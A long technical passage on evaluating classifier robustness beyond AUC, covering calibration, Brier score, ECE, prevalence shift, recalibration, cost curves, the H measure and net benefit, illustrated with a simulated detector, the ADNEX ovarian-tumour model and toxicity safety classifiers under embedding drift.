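In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of their model ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

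### Calibration plots, intercept and slope

To draw a calibration plot, an evaluator groups the inputs by predicted probability, then plots each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and its share of positives on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. With the fault above, the point for a prediction of 88% is at only 50% on the vertical axis.

Two numbers summarise the plot. Both come from the same kind of logistic regression that van Klaveren and colleagues used to split an AUC drop:

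actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope is b, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The intercept here is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is 0 for a calibrated classifier and negative if the predictions are too high on average. The fault gives an intercept of −2 and a slope of 1.

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women who were not in its development data. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, and its predictions had about the right spread, with a calibration slope of 0.93. But its calibration intercept was 0.81, so the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times what it predicted. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model's probabilities implied.

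A classifier can have a good calibration intercept and slope but still give inaccurate probabilities in part of the range, for example by overestimating both low and high risks and underestimating those in between. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave the correct class. Lower is better for both.

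Half of the inputs that should get 50% are positive. When the fault raises the predictions for these inputs to 88%, their Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.395 and their log loss from 0.69 to 1.13. Both measures are strictly proper, meaning that the correct probabilities score better on average than any other predictions. The measures differ most on extreme errors. Changing the prediction for a negative from 99% to 99.99% barely affects its squared error but doubles its log loss from 4.6 to 9.2. A few such errors can account for most of the log loss on a small test set.

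The Brier score also separates bad probabilities from lost information. Let c be the actual share of positives among inputs with prediction p. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is the Brier score that would remain if every prediction p were corrected to c. For the inputs at 88%, the calibration error is (0.881 − 0.5)² = 0.145 and the refinement is 0.25, the same as before the fault. An attack that mixes positives with negatives raises the refinement instead. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the same split for log loss and other proper measures.

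The split needs groups of inputs with the same prediction. If every score is different, each group has one member, c is always 0 or 1, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the split is exact if one first replaces each prediction with its group's average, although the result describes the grouped predictions and not the original ones.

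Brier scores from sets with different prevalence are not comparable. Predicting the prevalence μ for everyone gives a score of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at 50% prevalence but 0.0099 at 1%. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the Brier score by μ(1 − μ) and subtracting the result from 1. It is 0 for a classifier that always predicts μ and 1 for a perfect classifier.

### Why ECE is not enough

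Machine-learning papers most often report the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome. For n inputs, of which nₖ are in bin k,

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |average prediction in bin k − share of positives in bin k|

Many papers use a version based on confidence, the higher of the two class probabilities the classifier gives. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts.

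ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a filter gives 100 emails a 60% chance of being phishing, and 80 of them are. It gives another 100 emails an 80% chance, and 60 of them are. With one bin from 50% to 100%, the average prediction and the share of phishing are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.2. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of such cancellation within a bin.

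Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that predicts the prevalence for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If an attack made a classifier do this, its ECE could improve while its AUC fell to 0.5. The refinement term of the Brier score would reflect the loss.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a bin contains ten inputs that each have a 50% chance of being positive, the share of positives will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 inputs, the average difference is 1.3 points. A shifted set that is smaller than the clean set can therefore have a higher ECE even if calibration hasn't changed.

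Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by measuring how much a correction would help:

calibration error = loss of the original predictions − lowest loss after any recalibration

The best recalibration is unknown, so calibration error is estimated by fitting a recalibration to part of the data and measuring how much it reduces the loss on the rest. An imperfect recalibration reduces the loss by less than the best one would, so the estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error. With squared error as the loss, the true calibration error is the calibration term of the Brier score. The loss can also be chosen to give the average absolute gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, which ECE is meant to estimate.

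### When prevalence changes

A classifier that is calibrated at one prevalence will be miscalibrated at another, even if its AUC is the same. To correct a prediction when prevalence changes from π₀ to π₁, convert it to odds and use Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the correct odds are 9 × (1/99) = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083.

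When half the simulated detector's inputs are positive, the calibrated log-odds for a score x are 2x − 2, the logarithm of the ratio between the two bell curves at x. At that prevalence, 96% of the inputs to which this formula gives a probability of at least 90% are positive, but the share falls to 21% if the same formula is used at 1% prevalence.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that a mismatch in prevalence most often comes from the training data, because developers include extra examples of a rare disease to balance the classes. Robustness tests have the same problem. A detector calibrated for 1% prevalence will look badly miscalibrated on a test set that is half positive, so the evaluator should correct its predictions for the difference in prevalence before measuring calibration.

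The formula assumes that each class looks the same as before and only the proportions have changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a classifier's predictions should rise with the number of cases. But if worried people also come for testing earlier, with milder symptoms, the cases look different too, and the formula will give the wrong probabilities.

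The operator also needs to know the new prevalence. If the classes look the same as before, it can be estimated from unlabelled data:

prevalence = (share of inputs flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But the formula gives the wrong answer if the scores have shifted. If all the simulated detector's scores rose by 1, the formula would estimate a prevalence of 41% when the true prevalence is 10%, and correcting the probabilities for 41% would make them even less accurate.

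### Two detectors with the same AUC drop

Suppose two copies of the simulated detector are calibrated for inputs that are half positive. An attack moves the positives halfway towards the negatives. The first copy still converts a score x into log-odds of 2x − 2. The second switches to x − 0.5, which is correct for the attacked data. Both formulas preserve the order of the scores, so the AUC drop is 0.161 for both copies. The table gives each copy's accuracy at a probability threshold of 50%.

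| Detector | AUC | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.921 | 84% | 84% | 0.11 |
| After, still confident | 0.760 | 67% | 81% | 0.23 |
| After, now unsure | 0.760 | 69% | 69% | 0.20 |

The difference matters most when a system acts on confident predictions without human review. Suppose it decides automatically when the probability is at least 90% or at most 10%, and sends everything else to a person. Before the attack, it decides 48% of cases and gets 4% of those wrong. After the attack, the confident copy decides 38% of cases and gets 21% of those wrong, while the unsure copy decides only 5% and gets 7% of those wrong. With the unsure copy, reviewers have far more work, but the system makes far fewer mistakes on its own.

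The difference also matters to a doctor who tells patients their risk or anyone who combines probabilities from several classifiers. It doesn't matter to a moderator who reviews the 100 highest-scoring posts each day, because both copies would select the same posts.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) argues that calibration is the wrong target for deciding which cases to send to a person. In a study of software that traces blood vessels in images of the retina, the best rule for small review budgets removed 55% of errors by sending 12% of pixels for review. Recalibration didn't improve the choice of pixels. This is good evidence for systems with a fixed review budget, which need only a ranking by uncertainty, but weaker evidence about calibration in general, because recalibration barely changed ECE (0.038 before and after for one method, and 0.037 to 0.039 for the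 other). A system with a fixed probability cut-off, like the one above, still needs calibrated probabilities.

### Safety classifiers under embedding drift

Some safety classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. If developers update the language model but not the classifier, the embeddings may drift from those the classifier was trained on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this drift in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using classifiers that detect toxic comments. They trained logistic regressions on embeddings from two Qwen models, kept the classifiers fixed, and altered the embeddings of 2,000 test comments by increasing amounts.

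AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who had no labels and could monitor only confidence might have thought the classifier had become only slightly worse.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to how logistic regression calculates log-odds, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Noise in the embedding adds a random amount to this sum. This can turn a large positive sum into a large negative one, which reverses the prediction, but it doesn't systematically move sums closer to zero, where the classifier would be unsure.

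Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift by adding noise to embeddings rather than updating the model, and they say that real updates may behave differently. The noise may also have been larger than they describe. They treat noise of size 0.02 as 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula for random noise adds that amount to each of about 900 numbers, or roughly 60% of the length of an embedding scaled to length 1. They also report a similar collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it should shift all the classifier's log-odds by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged.

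The calibration results are inconsistent too. ECE rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure. Accuracy on the most confident predictions is 56% in the text and 36% in the figure. The study still shows how a classifier can fail while staying confident, but it's weak evidence of how much damage an ordinary update would do.

Tests on real text have also found poor calibration in safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared models that screen text for harmful content. Qwen3Guard was among the best on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it made more errors with over 90% confidence than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a screening model's verdict is correct. Even the best calibrated of these had an average ECE of 0.206 across 13 unfamiliar datasets.

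### Calibration under shift since 2019

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift, on images, text and online advertising. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

Their advertising test shows most clearly that calibration can differ between models with the same AUC drop. The model predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement, and they simulated shift by replacing some of its input categories with random ones. They compared the original model with a version corrected by temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one positive constant chosen on clean data. This cannot change the AUC, so both versions had the same AUC drop. But across the levels of shift, the corrected version had a worse median ECE (0.113 against 0.097)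 and a slightly worse median Brier score (0.391 against 0.385). These Brier scores apparently count both classes, which doubles the usual score. Most of the rise in the Brier score under shift came from its calibration term.

Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE under shift from 0.127 to 0.049 on a set of small photographs. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better, with a median of 0.037.

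*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older image classifiers with three recent ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The older networks tended to be overconfident and became more so under shift, while the recent ones were underconfident on clean images. On a newly collected test set, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones.

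Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. In the recent ones, this improved ECE by partly cancelling their underconfidence on clean data. The improvement therefore does not mean that they recognised the harder images. An evaluator who reports only the change in ECE would miss this cancellation, so a robustness report should also state whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident on each set.

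In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how well a loss of AUC predicts a loss of calibration. They tested 15 image encoders, networks that turn medical images into features for a classifier, on images altered by blur, compression and other damage. Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the correlation between the two losses was 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. A skin-image classifier using the MedGemma encoder still ranked images well, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113.

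### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability with a corrected one and leaves the classifier itself alone. The simplest kind adds a constant to the log-odds, which repairs an intercept error such as the fault that added 2. Temperature scaling corrects the spread, and logistic recalibration corrects both:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If b is positive, the correction is strictly increasing, so neither the AUC nor the AUC drop changes. Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps, which creates ties between scores, but these often have only a tiny effect on AUC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared score corrections on 140 AUCs. The strictly increasing corrections changed none of them, and those that created ties changed them by at most 0.0005.

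Recalibration can change AUC in two cases. If an attack has pushed AUC below 0.5, a regression fitted to the attacked data will have a negative b, which reverses the ranking. An evaluator who sees AUC rise sharply after recalibration should check the sign of b. If an operator recalibrates the scores from two hospitals separately, the AUC within each hospital stays the same, but the AUC for all patients together can change because patients from one hospital may move above or below patients from the other.

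For the confident copy of the simulated detector, the right correction after the attack is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It turns the confident copy into the unsure one and lowers the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.20. The remaining rise, from 0.11 to 0.20, is due to lost information, which recalibration cannot restore. No single correction suits a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, because halving the log-odds is right for the attacked inputs but makes the scores for the clean ones underconfident.

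Recalibrating on clean data reduces calibration error on clean data. Lin and colleagues cut ECE by 54–77% this way, with almost no change in AUC. But it may not help on shifted inputs. For a classifier of satellite images under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Recalibration can also make calibration worse, as Hekler and colleagues found when temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged images, probably because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the damage.

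An operator usually needs labelled data from the new conditions to repair calibration under shift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) used such labels to reduce the ECE of credit models on loans from a later period by 64–93%. The paper treats this as a diagnosis, not a fix a lender could have used, because the lender would not yet know which new loans would go bad.

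Correcting only the intercept takes few labels. For the simulated detector with half its inputs positive, the standard error of the intercept is about 1/√(0.112n), where n is the number of labelled inputs and 0.112 is the detector's refinement on clean data. With 50 labels, the margin of error is about ±0.8, small enough to correct most of a shift of 2. With 500 labels, it is about ±0.3. Estimating the slope as well, or drawing a reliable calibration plot, takes more labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 examples of the rarer class for assessing a model. The operator should test the correction on labels not used to fit it.

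In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report a partial remedy that doesn't require labels from the new conditions. They tested classifiers on eight real shifts, including changes of scanner, hospital and location. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten original images, improved calibration under shift. But it often worsened calibration on clean images, and it didn't help ensembles. Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration on both clean and shifted images.

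A classifier with better probabilities can still score worse on other measures. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score and log loss improved, but its accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold fell. The original model had underestimated the risk of cancer, so recalibration moved more women above the threshold. Doctors using the recalibrated model would miss fewer cancers but recommend more unnecessary operations, and accuracy weights these two errors equally.

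## Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether missing fewer cancers justifies more unnecessary operations depends on how much worse one error is than the other. A robustness test can account for this by weighting each kind of error by its harm and adding up the total.

Suppose the simulated detector screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. At the threshold of 2.33, the detector misses 62.8 positives on average and raises 99 false alarms, so

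expected cost = 20 × 62.8 + 1 × 99 = 1,355

Flagging nothing would cost 2,000. The table shows what happens when the scores change. The last column gives the lowest cost possible at any threshold on the new scores.

| Change in scores | AUC drop | Misses | False alarms | Cost at old threshold | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.8 | 99 | 1,355 | 1,197 |
| All rise by 1 | 0 | 25.0 | 914 | 1,415 | 1,197 |
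| All fall by 1 | 0 | 90.8 | 4 | 1,820 | 1,197 |
| Positives fall by 1 | 0.161 | 90.8 | 99 | 1,914 | 1,906 |

The AUC drop is zero in the first three rows, but when all the scores fall, the detector loses most of its savings over flagging nothing. The last two rows have nearly the same cost at the old threshold, although their AUC drops are 0 and 0.161. A new threshold can lower that cost by 623 when all the scores fall, but by only 8 when just the positives' scores fall.

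Even on clean data, 2.33 is not the cheapest threshold. At these costs the operator should use 1.80, which has an FPR of 3.6%.

Costs at a fixed threshold can also be averaged across a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, weighted by the share of each, which in general is not true of AUCs. If an attacker lowers the scores of one positive in ten by 1, the expected cost is 0.9 × 1,355 + 0.1 × 1,914 = 1,411, about the same as the cost when every score rises by 1.

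### The costs hidden in AUC

AUC can be calculated without choosing how to weigh misses against false alarms. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that it can still be read as an average of losses over many possible weightings, and that the classifier's own scores determine how much each weighting counts.

Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, so that c is 1/21 when a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1. Let π be the prevalence. With costs scaled to add up to 1, the loss per case at threshold t is

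loss = c(1 − π) × FPR(t) + (1 − c)π × (1 − TPR(t))

The derivation has four steps:

1. Let p(t) be the chance that an example with score t is positive. Flagging it costs c(1 − p(t)) on average, and leaving it costs (1 − c)p(t). These are equal when p(t) = c. If p rises with the score, each threshold t is therefore the cheapest one for a single value of c, namely p(t).
2. Choose a value of c by drawing an example at random from the test set and taking its p(t). Record the loss at the cheapest threshold, which is that example's own score.
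3. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be the score densities of the positives and negatives. A random example has score t with density g(t) = πf⁺(t) + (1 − π)f⁻(t), and by Bayes' rule p(t)g(t) = πf⁺(t) and (1 − p(t))g(t) = (1 − π)f⁻(t).
4. Averaging the loss over all the draws gives

average lowest loss = π(1 − π) ∫ [f⁺(t) × FPR(t) + f⁻(t) × (1 − TPR(t))] dt

Each of the two terms integrates to the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, which is 1 − AUC. Therefore

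average lowest loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

Nobody would choose the costs in step 2. For the simulated detector at 1% prevalence, half the weight falls on costs where a miss is more than 700 times as bad as a false alarm, and only 4% falls on ratios of 20 or less.

Hand's main objection is that the weights differ between classifiers, although the harm of a missed tumour doesn't depend on which program missed it. In one of Hand's examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the case where a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful gets about 70% of the weight for one curve and none for the other. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller.

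Hand was comparing different classifiers, but we can infer a consequence for AUC drops that the paper doesn't claim. An attack that changes a classifier's ROC curve also changes the weights given to different costs, so the clean and attacked AUCs average over costs differently. When the simulated detector's positives move halfway towards the negatives, the median cost ratio falls from about 700 to about 160. The AUC drop of 0.161 still correctly measures the fall in the share of correctly ordered pairs, but it doesn't measure the rise in cost under any single set of beliefs about how bad the errors are.

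### A reply that lets thresholds be wrong

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the algebra but reject the assumption that operators always use the cheapest threshold. An operator may not know how to find it, and the cheapest threshold on validation data may not be the cheapest on test data. They set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen example, whatever the costs are, and treat every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If half the examples are positive, and the costs are scaled so that equal ones give the ordinary error rate, then

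expected loss = ¼ + (1 − AUC)/2

The distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, both before and after an attack. Moving the positives halfway toward the negatives raises the simulated detector's expected loss from 0.289 to 0.370. This increase of 0.081 is half the drop in AUC. Even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of ¼, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

However, these thresholds come from the data being scored, so they change when an attack changes the scores. If every score falls by 1, the thresholds also fall by 1, and the expected loss stays at 0.289. If the thresholds came from the clean scores instead, the expected loss would rise to 0.314, even though AUC would not change. The reply justifies AUC as a measure for comparing classifiers, but not for an operator who keeps an old threshold.

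Some operators do let the threshold move. When a moderator reviews the 100 highest-scoring posts each day, the threshold rises and falls with the scores. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) works out which measure suits each way of choosing thresholds, and links AUC to "rate-driven" choices, where the operator decides what share of inputs to flag. *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2013), a later paper by Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos, calls AUC incoherent when each classification depends only on data about the object itself. That criticism does not cover the moderator, whose decision about a post also depends on how the other posts scored.

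### The H measure

Hand's alternative, the H measure, keeps the cheapest thresholds but fixes the weights on c in advance. The original default is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which gives c a weight of 6c(1 − c). This is highest when the two errors are equally costly and falls to zero at the extremes. Then

H = 1 − (average lowest loss) / (average lowest loss of an uninformative classifier)

H ranges from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. When half its inputs are positive, the simulated detector's H falls from 0.58 to 0.23 as the positives move halfway towards the negatives. Both figures use the same weights, so the drop reflects a real rise in average loss.

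H and AUC can disagree about which classifier is better. In one example, Hand used different sets of customer data to build two models that predicted whether bank customers would turn out good or bad. The first had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Hand reports no margins of error for these small differences, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank models differently.

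The default weights work poorly when positives are rare. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report hearing from researchers whose positives made up 2.4% and 0.032% of their data. With so few positives, treating the two errors as equally serious gives a low total loss to a classifier that flags nothing. They therefore proposed a new default, Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π. At 1% prevalence, it gives the most weight to the case where a miss is as serious as 99 false alarms. But the distribution is so wide that about half its weight is on cases where a miss is less serious than 2.4 false alarms.

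An evaluator with a rough idea of the costs can do better. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give a formula for centring the weights on a guess c̃:

Beta((k − 2)c̃ + 1, (k − 2)(1 − c̃) + 1)

A larger k means more confidence in the guess. If the guess is that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, a k of 100 puts about 90% of the weight on ratios between 9 and 40. A software package by Anagnostopoulos and Hand accepts such settings.

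H has two limitations as a measure of robustness. It assumes the threshold with the lowest expected loss on each dataset, so it doesn't change when all the scores rise or fall together. It also cannot go below 0, because an operator can always flag everything or nothing, so an attack that reverses the ranking looks no worse than one that makes the scores useless. H also depends on prevalence, so an evaluator has to use the same prevalence for the clean and attacked sets.

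### Cost curves

A cost curve shows the loss for every combination of costs and prevalence instead of averaging over them. The computer scientists Drummond and Holte introduced it. The horizontal axis is the share of the total possible cost that would come from misses:

x = π × miss cost / (π × miss cost + (1 − π) × false-alarm cost)

The vertical axis is x(1 − TPR) + (1 − x)FPR, the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. Each threshold gives a straight line from its FPR at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each x.

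In the screening example, x is 2,000 / 11,900 = 0.17. The line for the threshold of 2.33 runs from 0.01 to 0.63 on clean data, and from 0.09 to 0.25 after all the scores rise by 1. The two lines cross at x = 0.18, where, at 1% prevalence, a miss costs about 22 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs more than that, the rise in scores saves money because the threshold was too strict for those costs on clean data.

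The curve doesn't change when all the scores shift equally, for the same reason that H doesn't. To make it useful for measuring robustness, an evaluator can draw the line for the carried-over threshold above the curve for the attacked data. The gap between them is the extra loss from not refitting the threshold.

Flach and colleagues show that H is the area under a slightly modified cost curve, with c instead of x on the horizontal axis and Beta weights instead of equal ones. They think neither change is better justified than the original. Equal weights are just as arbitrary as Beta(2,2), but they keep the lines straight.

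### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses the classifier's probabilities directly. If a false alarm does 1/20 as much harm as a miss, it makes sense to flag any case with at least a 1/21 chance of being positive. For a probability threshold t and n cases,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in units of true positives. Flagging no one has a net benefit of 0, and a perfect classifier has a net benefit equal to the prevalence. A decision curve plots a classifier's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one.

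Suppose the simulated detector gives calibrated probabilities on clean data at 1% prevalence. The operator flags every case with a probability of at least 1/21, which corresponds to a score of 1.80. The table shows what happens if the scores change but the formula that converts them to probabilities doesn't.

| Change in scores | AUC drop | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 10,000 cases |
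|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.9 | 356 | 40.1 |
| All rise by 1 | 0 | 88.5 | 2,098 | −16.4 |
| All fall by 1 | 0 | 21.2 | 25 | 19.9 |
| Positives fall by 1 | 0.161 | 21.2 | 356 | 3.4 |

After a rise of 1, the operator would be better off flagging nothing than using the detector. This result is worse than that of the attack that lowered AUC by 0.161. Unlike the H measure and the cost curve, net benefit reflects the shift because it assumes the operator acts on the probabilities as the detector reports them.

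Van Calster and colleagues use net benefit to assess ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model that underestimated the risk of cancer. At the recommended threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as unnecessary advanced surgery, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Performing advanced surgery on every woman would give 0.428, so using the model instead was equivalent to finding about 15 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false positives.

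Recalibration lowered the model's accuracy at this threshold from 79% to 69% but slightly raised its net benefit, to 0.444. The recalibrated model missed 7 cancers instead of 20 and produced about 105 more false positives. If finding one cancer is worth nine false positives, finding 13 more is worth 117, so recalibration was slightly better overall.

A related measure, expected cost, is normally calculated at the threshold that minimizes it on the test data. Van Calster and colleagues point out that it is therefore unaffected by any change that preserves the ranking. The opening table avoids this problem by using the same costs with a threshold fixed beforehand.

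### Precision and prevalence

Many researchers use the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Recall is another name for TPR, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It makes false alarms visible when negatives vastly outnumber positives. At the threshold of 2.33 and 1% prevalence, only 27% of the simulated detector's flags are correct, even though its FPR is 1%.

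But precision changes with prevalence even if the classifier and the two classes stay the same. On a test set that is half positive, the precision at that threshold is 97%. Prevalence also affects how much precision falls after a shift. If all the scores rise by 1, precision falls from 27% to 8% at 1% prevalence, but only from 97% to 89% at 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence, and for an uninformative classifier it equals the prevalence. A drop in this area between two hospitals may mean only that the disease is rarer at the second one. An evaluator can use the formula above to adjust both test sets to the same prevalence before comparing their curves.

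The area under the precision-recall curve shares a weakness with AUC. It doesn't change if all the scores shift equally, because each threshold moves to another point on the same curve.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the area under the precision-recall curve for medical models. They reject the common claim that AUC is misleading when positives are rare, arguing that AUC measures ranking and was never meant to reflect how much each kind of error matters. They object that precision and recall leave out true negatives, which matter in medicine because each one is a healthy person spared treatment. They accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some other applications.

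### AUC as accuracy averaged over prevalences

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give AUC another meaning, in which prevalence varies instead of costs. Start with calibrated scores and reweight the data so that half the examples are positive. Draw an example at random, and let t be its probability of being positive. Now imagine a population with prevalence 1 − t, correct the classifier's probabilities for that prevalence, flag everything above 50% and record the accuracy. The average accuracy over all such draws is the AUC. (The theorem as printed contains a stray factor of ½, which would give a perfect classifier an accuracy of 2.)

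Under this reading, the scores again determine the weights, so AUC is less of a test of robustness to changing prevalence than it appears. For the simulated detector, 16% of the draws give a prevalence below 5%. After the attack that moves the positives halfway, fewer than 1% do. Someone screening for a rare disease would be comparing two averages taken mostly over populations where the disease is more common, and the second would hardly include populations like theirs. The reading also assumes calibrated scores, so AUC describes the accuracy the classifier would have after calibration, rather than its accuracy in use.

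Flores and colleagues propose that the evaluator fix the cost ratio and state the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. Their score is the average net benefit over that range, using a version of net benefit that rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. They weight the average evenly over the log-odds of the prevalence, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. The score is a form of log loss that treats any probability outside the relevant range as if it were at the nearest edge, so errors that could not affect a decision don't count.

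The method uses a range instead of a Beta distribution because few doctors could say how wide the distribution should be. It assumes that each class looks the same at every prevalence. An attack changes how the classes look, so this assumption doesn't hold between the clean and attacked sets, but an evaluator can calculate the score separately on each set with the same costs and range.

The researchers use predictions of death in intensive care as an example. AUC and accuracy were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. When the researchers compared the groups at equal prevalence, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients because of poor calibration. The public data contained too few African American patients to establish that this result holds more widely.

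### What the STRATOS group recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. Their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. They used two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, though not necessarily strictly proper, which means that wrong probabilities may tie with the correct ones on average but not beat them. Second, it should either describe purely statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors, without mixing the two.

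Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither. Accuracy and the other measures based on flagged and unflagged cases fail the first criterion at most useful thresholds, which is how recalibrating ADNEX could make its accuracy worse. The group recommends reporting four things:

- AUC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical utility
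- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each class

The group lists AUC because it measures ranking cleanly, but says that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful. By the same reasoning, a small drop in AUC doesn't make a model safe to keep using, however small the drop is. The plot of probabilities is especially helpful after a shift because it would show immediately that both classes had moved.

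The group advises against partial AUC, which may seem to conflict with measuring detection at low false-positive rates. It argues that a limit on FPR doesn't correspond to a fixed weighting of misses against false alarms. For the simulated detector, a threshold set for a 1% FPR is the best choice at 1% prevalence if a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence the ratio is 70, and at 10% it is 0.6. An operator who picked 1% by habit has therefore chosen a weighting without knowing it. But some limits are real constraints, such as the number of alerts that staff can check or the number of false accusations that a university will tolerate. In those cases the operator needs to know the TPR at the required FPR, and net benefit can supplement it.

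### When nobody knows the costs

The usual objection to all these measures is that costs are rarely known. Hand concedes that they are hard to determine even in banking, where one might expect them to be clear. But people can often rule out most of the possible values. Adams and Hand (1999), in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, point out that using AUC instead essentially assumes that nothing is known about the relative severity of the errors.

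The practical solution is to report net benefit over a range of probability thresholds. For the ADNEX model, doctors from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, and a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. The model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one throughout this range, so the doctors didn't need to agree on a single threshold.

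The same can be done for a robustness test. The table gives the simulated detector's expected cost per 10,000 cases at the old threshold of 2.33, for three costs of a miss.

| Change in scores | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 413 | 1,355 | 3,239 |
| All rise by 1 | 1,040 | 1,415 | 2,166 |
| All fall by 1 | 458 | 1,820 | 4,543 |
| Positives fall by 1 | 553 | 1,914 | 4,637 |
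| Detector switched off | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

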